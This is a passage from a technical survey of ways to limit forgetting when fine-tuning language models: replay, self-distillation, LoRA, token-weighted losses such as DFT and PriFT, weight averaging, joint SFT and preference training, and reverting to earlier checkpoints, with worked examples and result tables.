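Ordinary next-token training on that public data made forgetting worse than using no replay at all. Marek and colleagues suggest this happened because the model had to learn a second new kind of text as well as the chip code. Suppose the replay text continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the original model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "a" a probability of 0.4. Next-token training pushes the probability of "Paris" towards 1, while the KL penalty keeps both probabilities where they were. The penalty is therefore safer when the replay data is a substitute for the original training data.

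This kind of replay needs the original model's probabilities, which take extra computation. If each replay batch is a quarter of the size of the main batch, as in most of the experiments, training takes about a third more computation. Replay can offset some of this by making higher learning rates safer. In the small language models tested, it allowed much faster training without the forgetting that a high rate would otherwise cause.

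Replay protects only the abilities that the replay data exercises. General English text may do little to preserve a model's French or its conversational behaviour, so the mix should include every ability the developer wants to keep. Replay also can't create spare capacity in a model that has none, or replace earlier exposure to a domain. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), models whose pretraining included the domain's data kept their advantage at every level of replay.

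### Training on the model's own answers

Self-distillation trains the model on its own answers to the new prompts, rather than adding old material as replay does. The developer asks the model to answer each SFT prompt and keeps a correct answer. If the model can't produce one, the developer gives it the reference answer to rephrase. Yu and colleagues describe recent methods that combine both kinds of answer.

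The model already gives its own wording a fairly high probability, so training on it should require a smaller change. Joshi and colleagues provide direct evidence. Their version of self-distillation achieved more than twice the bar exam gain of ordinary SFT within the same limit on forgetting.

A comparison of datasets also suggests that familiar answers help. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics solutions and tested it on five benchmarks. Its average accuracy rose from 21.0% before SFT to 40.1% with 100,000 examples written by another Qwen model, but only to 23.5% with 100,000 from a different public collection. With 7,400 school-level problems, it fell to 9.5%. The datasets also differ in difficulty, quality and size, so the source of the answers can't explain the whole gap.

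Self-distillation requires generating and checking many answers before SFT begins. Eight attempts at each of 3,000 prompts produce 24,000 answers. If the model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will get at least one correct answer in eight attempts only 57% of the time. A developer who discards the unsolved problems will train mostly on easier ones. Having the model rewrite the reference answer avoids this, but a small model may copy it badly or introduce mistakes.

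Self-distillation is also a poor way to teach new facts unless they are in the prompt when the model writes the training answers. It doesn't prevent over-confidence by itself, because training for many epochs on a single answer pushes that answer's probability towards 1, even if the model wrote it. Keeping several correct answers per prompt would help.

### LoRA and weight penalties

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) tested LoRA on code and mathematics, mainly with Llama-2-7B, and found that it learned less than full fine-tuning but also forgot less. Later comparisons have weakened the claim that LoRA forgets less, especially those that used a suitable learning rate for full fine-tuning.

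Marek and colleagues pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning, and adding a KL penalty on replay text reduced forgetting the most. But they used the same low learning rate for every method, and LoRA usually needs a higher one. That could explain why LoRA learned less, though it is harder to see why it would forget more. A developer who uses LoRA should therefore check for forgetting as carefully as with full fine-tuning and consider adding replay.

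An older approach is to penalise changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation in 2017, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

Here $F_i$ estimates how sensitive the old predictions are to weight $i$. In the two-weight model, the old output depends only on $w_1$, so $F_1$ is 1 and $F_2$ is 0. The penalty therefore leaves $w_2$ free to change, and training reaches (1, −1), which solves both tasks. If $\lambda$ and both $F$ values were 1, training would stop at (1/3, 1/3), with a loss of 0.22 on each task.

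The method stores two extra numbers for every weight, and estimating $F$ still requires old data or a good substitute. Its larger weakness is that it scores each weight separately, even though a language model's predictions depend on many weights acting together. A KL penalty on replay text avoids this problem by constraining the predictions directly.

### Preserving diversity and limiting each step

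Two other methods change the SFT loss itself, so that the model becomes certain more slowly. GEM, which Ziniu Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, aims to preserve diversity. Let $p$ be the model's next-token probabilities and $e$ a list with a 1 for the example's token and 0 elsewhere. Ordinary SFT pushes the logits in the direction $e - p$. The simplest form of GEM uses

$$e - q, \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\beta}}$$

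where $\beta$ is less than 1, which makes $q$ more concentrated than $p$. Suppose the model gives the example's token 0.80 and two alternatives 0.15 and 0.05. With $\beta$ at 0.7, $q$ is about 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The upward push on the example's token is then 0.10 instead of 0.20, and the downward pushes on the alternatives are also weaker. GEM therefore eases off earlier and leaves the alternatives with more probability.

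This needs no second model and little extra computation. But training keeps raising the probability of the example's token as long as it is below 1, so enough repetition of a single answer can still make the model certain of it. Wang and colleagues say GEM could help later reinforcement learning, but they left it out of their own comparison.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, which led to better scores after reinforcement learning than ordinary SFT did, borrows its limit from PPO. The method compares the current model with a recent snapshot of itself and maximises

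$$\min(r_t,\,1+\varepsilon), \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{snapshot}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If the snapshot gives a token a probability of 0.20 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the loss stops raising that probability once it reaches 0.24. Training then continues on other tokens until the next snapshot.

However, each new snapshot raises the limit. After nine rounds, a token that gains the full 20% each time would go from a probability of 0.20 to nearly 1. The method prevents sudden changes, but a developer still has to decide when to stop training.

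### Weighting tokens by their probability

Ordinary SFT pushes hardest on the tokens that a model finds least likely. *Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* identifies these tokens as the main cause of lost knowledge. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) narrows the blame to tokens that the model finds unlikely because it is confident in a different one. Several new methods therefore give each token a weight, $m_t$:

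$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) uses the model's current probability of the token, $p_t$, as the weight. It treats the weight as a constant when calculating the gradient, so the push on the token's logit changes from $1-p_t$ to $p_t(1-p_t)$:

| Probability of the example's token | Push under ordinary SFT | Push under DFT |
|---|---|---|
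| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

DFT gives almost no weight to tokens the model considers unlikely, which protects the model from examples that conflict with what it has already learned. But these token weights change as the model trains. Wang and colleagues found that tokens with high initial probabilities quickly approached a probability of 1, while those with the lowest fell towards 0. Compared with ordinary SFT, DFT raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy from 23.5% to 35.9% but lowered its Pass@16 from 55.5% to 53.9%.

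*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) attributes DFT's instability to this drift and adds a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. Lin and colleagues instead set a minimum token weight, so that every token still contributes to training.

PriFT takes its weights from a frozen copy of the model as it was before SFT. The simpler version, PriFT-prob, uses that copy's probability of each token:

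$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PriFT-prob}} = -\sum_t \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This differs from DFT only in where the weights come from, yet it raised Pass@16 on the same model from 53.9% to 68.6%. The copy has to be of the original model. When Wang and colleagues used a copy that had already trained on 2,000 examples with DFT, much of the benefit disappeared.

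The second version, PriFT-mass, either trains on a token fully or drops it. It adds up the original probabilities of all tokens no more likely than the example's token, and keeps that token if the total is at least 0.5. If the original probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, PriFT-mass keeps the second token, whose total is 0.6, and drops the third, whose total is 0.3. This method avoids giving most of the weight to easy tokens such as punctuation.

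#### PriFT after reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues then ran DAPO, a variant of GRPO, starting from four kinds of SFT checkpoint and using the same settings for each. The table shows averages over five mathematics tests, where accuracy is the mean over 16 attempts.

| SFT method | 1.5B: accuracy before → after | 1.5B: Pass@16 after | 8B: accuracy before → after | 8B: Pass@16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
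| Ordinary SFT | 17.8% → 32.2% | 61.6% | 23.2% → 42.7% | 70.2% |
| DFT | 31.4% → 35.2% | 59.1% | 36.4% → 39.6% | 59.4% |
| PriFT-prob | 31.4% → 38.6% | 66.0% | 36.7% → 46.2% | 70.2% |
| PriFT-mass | 32.7% → 39.0% | 67.2% | 39.2% → 47.7% | 67.6% |

Both versions of PriFT had higher final accuracy than the other methods at both model sizes. With the 8-billion-parameter model, DFT scored far higher than ordinary SFT before reinforcement learning but lower afterwards, another case of a model with a good SFT score being a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. PriFT did not clearly preserve more variety than ordinary SFT in the larger model, since PriFT-prob only matched ordinary SFT's Pass@16.

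The ordinary SFT runs may have been a weak baseline. The original 8-billion-parameter model scored 29.9%, so one epoch of ordinary SFT made it worse. The learning rate was $5\times10^{-5}$, fifty times the rate that Lin and colleagues usually found sufficient. A lower rate might have closed some of the gap. The comparison also doesn't include a model that went straight to reinforcement learning. Because SFT lasted only one epoch, it doesn't test whether PriFT prevents the harm from a long run.

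There is some evidence that PriFT preserves existing skills. On HumanEval+, a test of basic programming, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 82.9% before SFT on code, 68.3% after ordinary SFT and 78.7% after PriFT-mass. But this test is close to the training task, so it provides little information about whether PriFT preserves a model's French or general knowledge.

PriFT needs one extra pass through the data to calculate the weights, which adds about 33% to the computation for one epoch of training and 17% for two. The developer can store the weights before training starts and then doesn't need to keep a second model in memory.

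PriFT's main weakness is that a token may be unlikely because it contains something the model has yet to learn. If the examples teach the name of a new drug, the original model will give that name a very low probability, and PriFT may discard it. PriFT-prob is especially vulnerable to this, and Wang and colleagues designed PriFT-mass partly to reduce the problem. PriFT still performed well on medical questions with Llama-2-7B, but they leave to future work tasks where the original model has little prior knowledge. For such tasks, ordinary SFT with a low learning rate and replay is probably safer.

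## Repairing an over-trained checkpoint or combining the stages

Replay, gentler losses and lower learning rates help only if the developer chooses them before SFT. A developer who already has an over-trained checkpoint can average its weights with the base model's, retrain it briefly on old data, go back to an earlier checkpoint or start again. A new run could also combine SFT and preference optimisation into a single stage.

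### Averaging the weights with the base model

Averaging keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of every change that SFT made to the weights, as in the repair by Liu and colleagues. The result is a single model of the usual size, so running it needs no extra compute. For a model fine-tuned with LoRA, averaging multiplies the added term $BA$ by $\alpha$.

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) popularised the method under the name WiSE-FT. The experiments used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, raised its accuracy there from 76.6% to 86.2%, but its average accuracy on five related test sets, which included sketches and unusual photographs, fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models equally gave better results than either model on both measures,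 with 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the other sets.

Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually gives a model no better than guessing. Averaging worked here because the fine-tuned model had started from the original one, and accuracy stayed high along the straight line between their weights. Wortsman and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ of 0.5 when a developer has no better information, but they tested only image classifiers.

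The two-weight model shows a limit of weight averaging. SFT moved its weights from (1, 1) to (0, 0), so an equal average is (0.5, 0.5). Training moved in a straight line and had already passed through that point, so averaging does no better than stopping early. No average of the two reaches (1, −1), which solves both tasks. In a real network, the training path bends, and an average can be better than any checkpoint along it.

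#### Tests on small language models

Dang and colleagues report the most encouraging results. They averaged the last SFT checkpoint of their small mathematics models with the first-epoch checkpoint instead of the base model. With a suitable weight $\alpha$, the averaged model had a higher Pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher Pass@k than the early one. When they sampled several answers from Gemma-2-2B and selected one by majority vote or with a reward model, the averaged model did 5% to 7% better than the last checkpoint on MATH-500.

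Starting GRPO from the averaged model gave a higher Pass@1 with less data than starting from either the last checkpoint or the early checkpoint with the best Pass@4. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, also increased variety but made individual answers less accurate.

Restoring variety before reinforcement learning matters because that stage may not create any. Dang and colleagues proved this for a simple problem with several equally good strategies and one bad one. Without a KL penalty, training eventually settles on a single good strategy. A basic form of reinforcement learning with the penalty keeps the good strategies in their original proportions, so a checkpoint that uses one correct method nine times as often as another will still do so after training.

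Evidence that averaging reduces forgetting is weaker. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) describes a 135-million-parameter model whose average on six benchmarks was 41.41% before SFT and 41.37% after it. Averaging the two checkpoints with $\alpha = 0.875$ gave 41.50%, but $\alpha = 0.75$ gave 41.33%, lower than either original. SFT had barely lowered the benchmark average, so there was little to repair, and the paper describes the differences as too small to establish a benefit.

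Thede and colleagues tried to repair a clearer loss of ability in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on legal data. They tested plain averaging and several versions of TIES and DARE, which discard many of the weight changes before merging. Every method that recovered more of the old abilities lost more of the legal skill. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* also concludes that merging does not reliably reduce forgetting. *Model Merging* (2026), an overview, describes merging to reduce forgetting as common but less systematically studied than other uses of merging.

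#### When averaging loses the new skill

Averaging weakens everything SFT taught, so a skill that SFT has barely established may disappear. Suppose that after the France prompt, the base model scores another quiz question at 5 and "Paris." at 2, and SFT raises the score of "Paris." to 6. If scores change in proportion to the weights, an equal average gives "Paris." a score of 4, and the model goes back to writing quiz questions. Keeping the skill requires an $\alpha$ above 0.75. If a long SFT run had raised the score to 12, the equal average would be 7 and the skill would survive. Averaging is therefore safer for a heavily over-trained checkpoint than for a moderately trained one.

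*CFA* (2026) tested averaging on Qwen3-VL-2B, a model for images and text, after reinforcement learning on a navigation task. The averaged model scored more than 15 points below the 86.95% that the paper's own method achieved. Merging can also damage old abilities. In *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026), combining several specialised versions of Qwen3-1.7B lowered its score on a basic programming test to 21.7, while further training of the merged model brought it to 50.0. Combining several specialised models is harder than averaging one checkpoint with its own base model.

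A lower score immediately after averaging isn't always a problem if reinforcement learning comes next. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the repaired model lost nearly half its score after averaging but scored higher than the unrepaired model after reinforcement learning. Before DPO, the developer should also make the averaged model the reference policy. Otherwise DPO will still measure change from the over-trained checkpoint.

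### Training on both objectives together

*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen et al., 2024) examines how preference optimisation makes a model forget what it learned in SFT, not how SFT makes it forget what it learned in pretraining. Joint training can help a model retain what it learned in SFT, but it won't preserve the model's ability to use French unless the training data contains some French.

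They judge a model by a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

They prove that, for some datasets, training in sequence never gets close to the lowest possible value of this sum, however long both stages last. The proof assumes that both stages have the same number of steps and that an answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features of limited size, which in effect means that only the model's last layer learns. It covers DPO followed by SFT, as when a developer fine-tunes a finished chat model. For the usual order, with SFT first, the evidence is experimental.

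The proof uses a model with a single weight, $w$, and these losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \ln(1+e^{w/2+5}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \ln(1+e^{-w/2})$$

| $w$ | DPO loss | SFT loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.69 | 5.01 | 2.85 |
| −5 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| 0 | 5.01 | 0.69 | 2.85 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 0.31 | 3.16 |

A long DPO stage pushes $w$ below −10, and an equally long SFT stage then brings it back above 0. The average loss ends up at least 0.25 above its minimum, and more training doesn't help.

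This result is weaker than it may sound because the model has only one weight. The two datasets pull that weight in opposite directions, so even the best compromise does badly on both. A real model has many more ways to satisfy two objectives, but training on one objective at a time may not reach them, just as the earlier two-weight model never reached (1, −1).

#### ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT

An alternative is to compute both losses at every step, which increased training time by up to 58% for Llama-3-8B. Fernando and colleagues propose two methods that need less compute because they alternate between the objectives. ALRIGHT makes each update on preference pairs with probability $\lambda$ and on SFT examples otherwise. Under the same assumptions about the model, they prove that its combined loss approaches the minimum as training continues.

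MAXRIGHT trains on whichever objective is further from its best achievable loss, after weighting. Suppose the weights are equal, the DPO loss is 0.5 with a best value of 0.3, and the SFT loss is 1.6 with a best value of 1.2. The SFT gap is larger (0.4 versus 0.2), so the next update uses SFT examples. The method needs separate runs beforehand to estimate the two best values. To save time, it compares the losses only about every ten steps.

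The experiments applied the methods to Llama-3-8B with LoRA, using 24,000 example answers written by GPT-4 and 6,000 preference pairs from a different dataset. GPT-4-Turbo compared each model's answers with the chosen answers in the preference data. The table gives the share of comparisons each model won.

| Method | $\lambda$ = 0.25, or 3 epochs of SFT and 1 of DPO | $\lambda$ = 0.5, or 2 and 2 | $\lambda$ = 0.75, or 1 and 3 |
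|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | 57.2% | 65.6% | 59.4% |
| Both losses at every step | 81.9% | 84.2% | 88.4% |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6% | 86.1% | 83.8% |

These improvements are large, but they may be overstated because the judge, GPT-4, is biased towards its own style. When asked what goes in a tackle box, the model trained in sequence began "Lures for fish. And stuff." The jointly trained models gave fuller answers, more like the GPT-4 examples used in SFT. The sequential model had evidently lost much of that style.

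The gains on MMLU, the general knowledge test, were smaller and less consistent. The two alternating methods scored from 0.8 points below to 2.8 points above sequential training.

The conflict between the two datasets probably matters a lot. A developer whose preference pairs have the same style as the SFT examples, as in Zephyr, should have less to gain from joint training. The experiment also can't show whether long SFT is harmful, because each extra epoch of SFT meant one fewer epoch of DPO.

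### One loss for SFT and preferences

ORPO, which Jiwoo Hong, Noah Lee and James Thorne introduced in 2024, needs only one dataset and one stage. It adds a penalty to the SFT loss when the rejected answer is too likely compared with the chosen one. Let $p^+$ and $p^-$ be the typical probability per token (the geometric mean) of the chosen and rejected answers. The loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\ln p^+ - \lambda \ln \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p^+}{1-p^+} - \ln\frac{p^-}{1-p^-}\right)$$

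The first term is ordinary SFT on the chosen answer, averaged over its tokens. The second compares the odds of the two answers. If both answers have a probability of 0.8, the first term is 0.22 and the second, before multiplying by $\lambda$, is 0.69. If the rejected answer's probability falls to 0.5, the chosen answer's odds are four times the rejected answer's, and the second term falls to 0.22. The second term counteracts a side effect of ordinary SFT, which at first makes rejected answers more likely along with the chosen ones.

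ORPO doesn't use a reference policy, so an over-trained checkpoint can't serve as one. Developers can still run ORPO after SFT, as in the study of software flaws, but it then starts from the checkpoint's weights. ORPO also does nothing specific to protect old abilities, and its first term can still make a model over-confident if training lasts too long. Fernando and colleagues point out that methods that combine the stages, such as ORPO, also prevent developers from using separate datasets for SFT and preferences.

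#### Adding SFT or pretraining data to the second stage

A developer can instead keep the two stages and add an SFT term to the preference loss. In the earlier DPO example, the chosen answer's probability fell from 0.10 to 0.05 and the rejected answer's fell from 0.10 to 0.01. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this lowered the DPO loss by 0.08. If the developer adds the SFT loss on the chosen answer, multiplied by 0.2, that term rises by 0.14. The same change now raises the total loss, so training no longer favours it. The SFT term keeps the chosen answer likely, but like ORPO it doesn't restore abilities that the SFT data didn't cover.

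InstructGPT's developers used pretraining text for that purpose. Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO lowered the model's scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They therefore added a third term to the quantity that PPO maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

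The first part of the objective is the reward minus the usual KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model. The last term rewards the model for predicting pretraining text well, so it is a form of replay. Adding this term greatly reduced the performance losses, although the model still trailed GPT-3 on some tests, including translation. Making the KL penalty 100 times stronger did not eliminate the losses. That penalty can only keep the model near the SFT checkpoint, whereas training on pretraining text directly exercises the model's older abilities.

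### Is combining the stages better than running them in order?

Many recent methods for training reasoning models mix SFT with reinforcement learning instead of running one after the other. LUFFY, for example, adds an expert's solution to each group of answers in GRPO, and SRFT applies both losses to every batch. Their developers reported better results than SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

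*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this apparent advantage to faulty SFT baselines. Training software often splits a batch into smaller parts and adds up their gradients. In one configuration of the widely used DeepSpeed training library, a bug discarded every part except the first. A second bug, in the OpenRLHF framework, gave each part equal weight regardless of length. If one part had 100 answer tokens and another had 900, each token in the first counted nine times as much as each token in the second. Fixing both bugs raised an SFT model's average score by 5.7 points.

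They then compared properly trained models with the mixed methods, using scores from the original papers for most of them. The table gives averages on mathematics tests, and the tests differed slightly between the two models.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2% | 33.9% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0% | 43.7% |
| Best mixed method | 53.2% | 21.5% |

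The gap was much larger for Llama, which had seen less mathematics in pretraining. After SFT, about 60% of its attempts earned a reward at the start of reinforcement learning. With the two mixed methods that Limozin and colleagues reran, the share started near zero and never passed 30%.

One of the mixed methods, SRFT, did better than the sequential model outside mathematics, averaging 62.5% on three tests with Qwen, compared with 59.9%. The mixed methods were all run without a separate SFT stage first, so they might still be useful after one.

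The baseline for SRFT was probably trained too briefly for its low SFT learning rate, which was a tenth of the one Limozin and colleagues used. When they reproduced that run, its average score was 5.5 points lower than with their own settings.

These results don't contradict those of Fernando and colleagues. Limozin and colleagues used the same mathematics problems in both stages and rewarded correct answers, so the second stage was unlikely to undo the first. They did not test DPO, and all their SFT runs lasted three epochs, so their results don't show the effect of longer SFT. Yu and colleagues also cite a study in which SFT followed by reinforcement learning, interleaved training and merging could all do worse than reinforcement learning alone. A separate SFT stage is a strong default for a model that can't yet solve the task, but some models may not need it.

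### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

The simplest repair is to go back to an earlier SFT checkpoint, which only requires having saved one. A one-billion-parameter model takes up about 2 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so eight checkpoints need about 16 gigabytes.

Starting from an earlier checkpoint worked better for the chemistry model in *Solvent* and for the models that Dang and colleagues trained. The main drawback is having to search for the right checkpoint, and Liu and colleagues warn that the result of this search can depend on the reinforcement learning settings and on chance.

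If a high learning rate caused the forgetting, returning to an earlier checkpoint may not help, because the forgetting can begin early in training. The developer then needs a new run, with settings chosen for both the new skill and the old abilities, as Joshi and colleagues recommend. If SFT has only suppressed an ability, brief retraining on old data may restore it. The retraining should also include some of the SFT examples, or it may erase the new skill. Marek and colleagues tested replay during fine-tuning, not as a later repair.

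| Option | What it needs | When to try it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Saved checkpoints | Pass@k has fallen since an earlier point in SFT | Early damage remains |
| Average with the base model | Base weights | The checkpoint is heavily over-trained and old abilities have declined | May lose the new skill |
| Average with an early SFT checkpoint | One saved checkpoint | The model has become over-confident | Restores only what the early checkpoint still had |
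| Brief retraining | Old data or a good substitute, plus some SFT examples | The model has suppressed an ability but not lost it | Covers only the abilities in the data |
| New SFT run | The SFT data, and old data if it uses replay | The learning rate was too high or the data too narrow | Repeats the cost of SFT |
| Joint run | SFT examples and preference pairs | The second stage keeps undoing the first | Does not protect pretraining abilities by itself |

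Repeating SFT with better settings can take less computation than one full trial of the next stage from a doubtful checkpoint. By the method Limozin and colleagues used to estimate computation, their three epochs of SFT took about a fifth as much as 500 steps of reinforcement learning.
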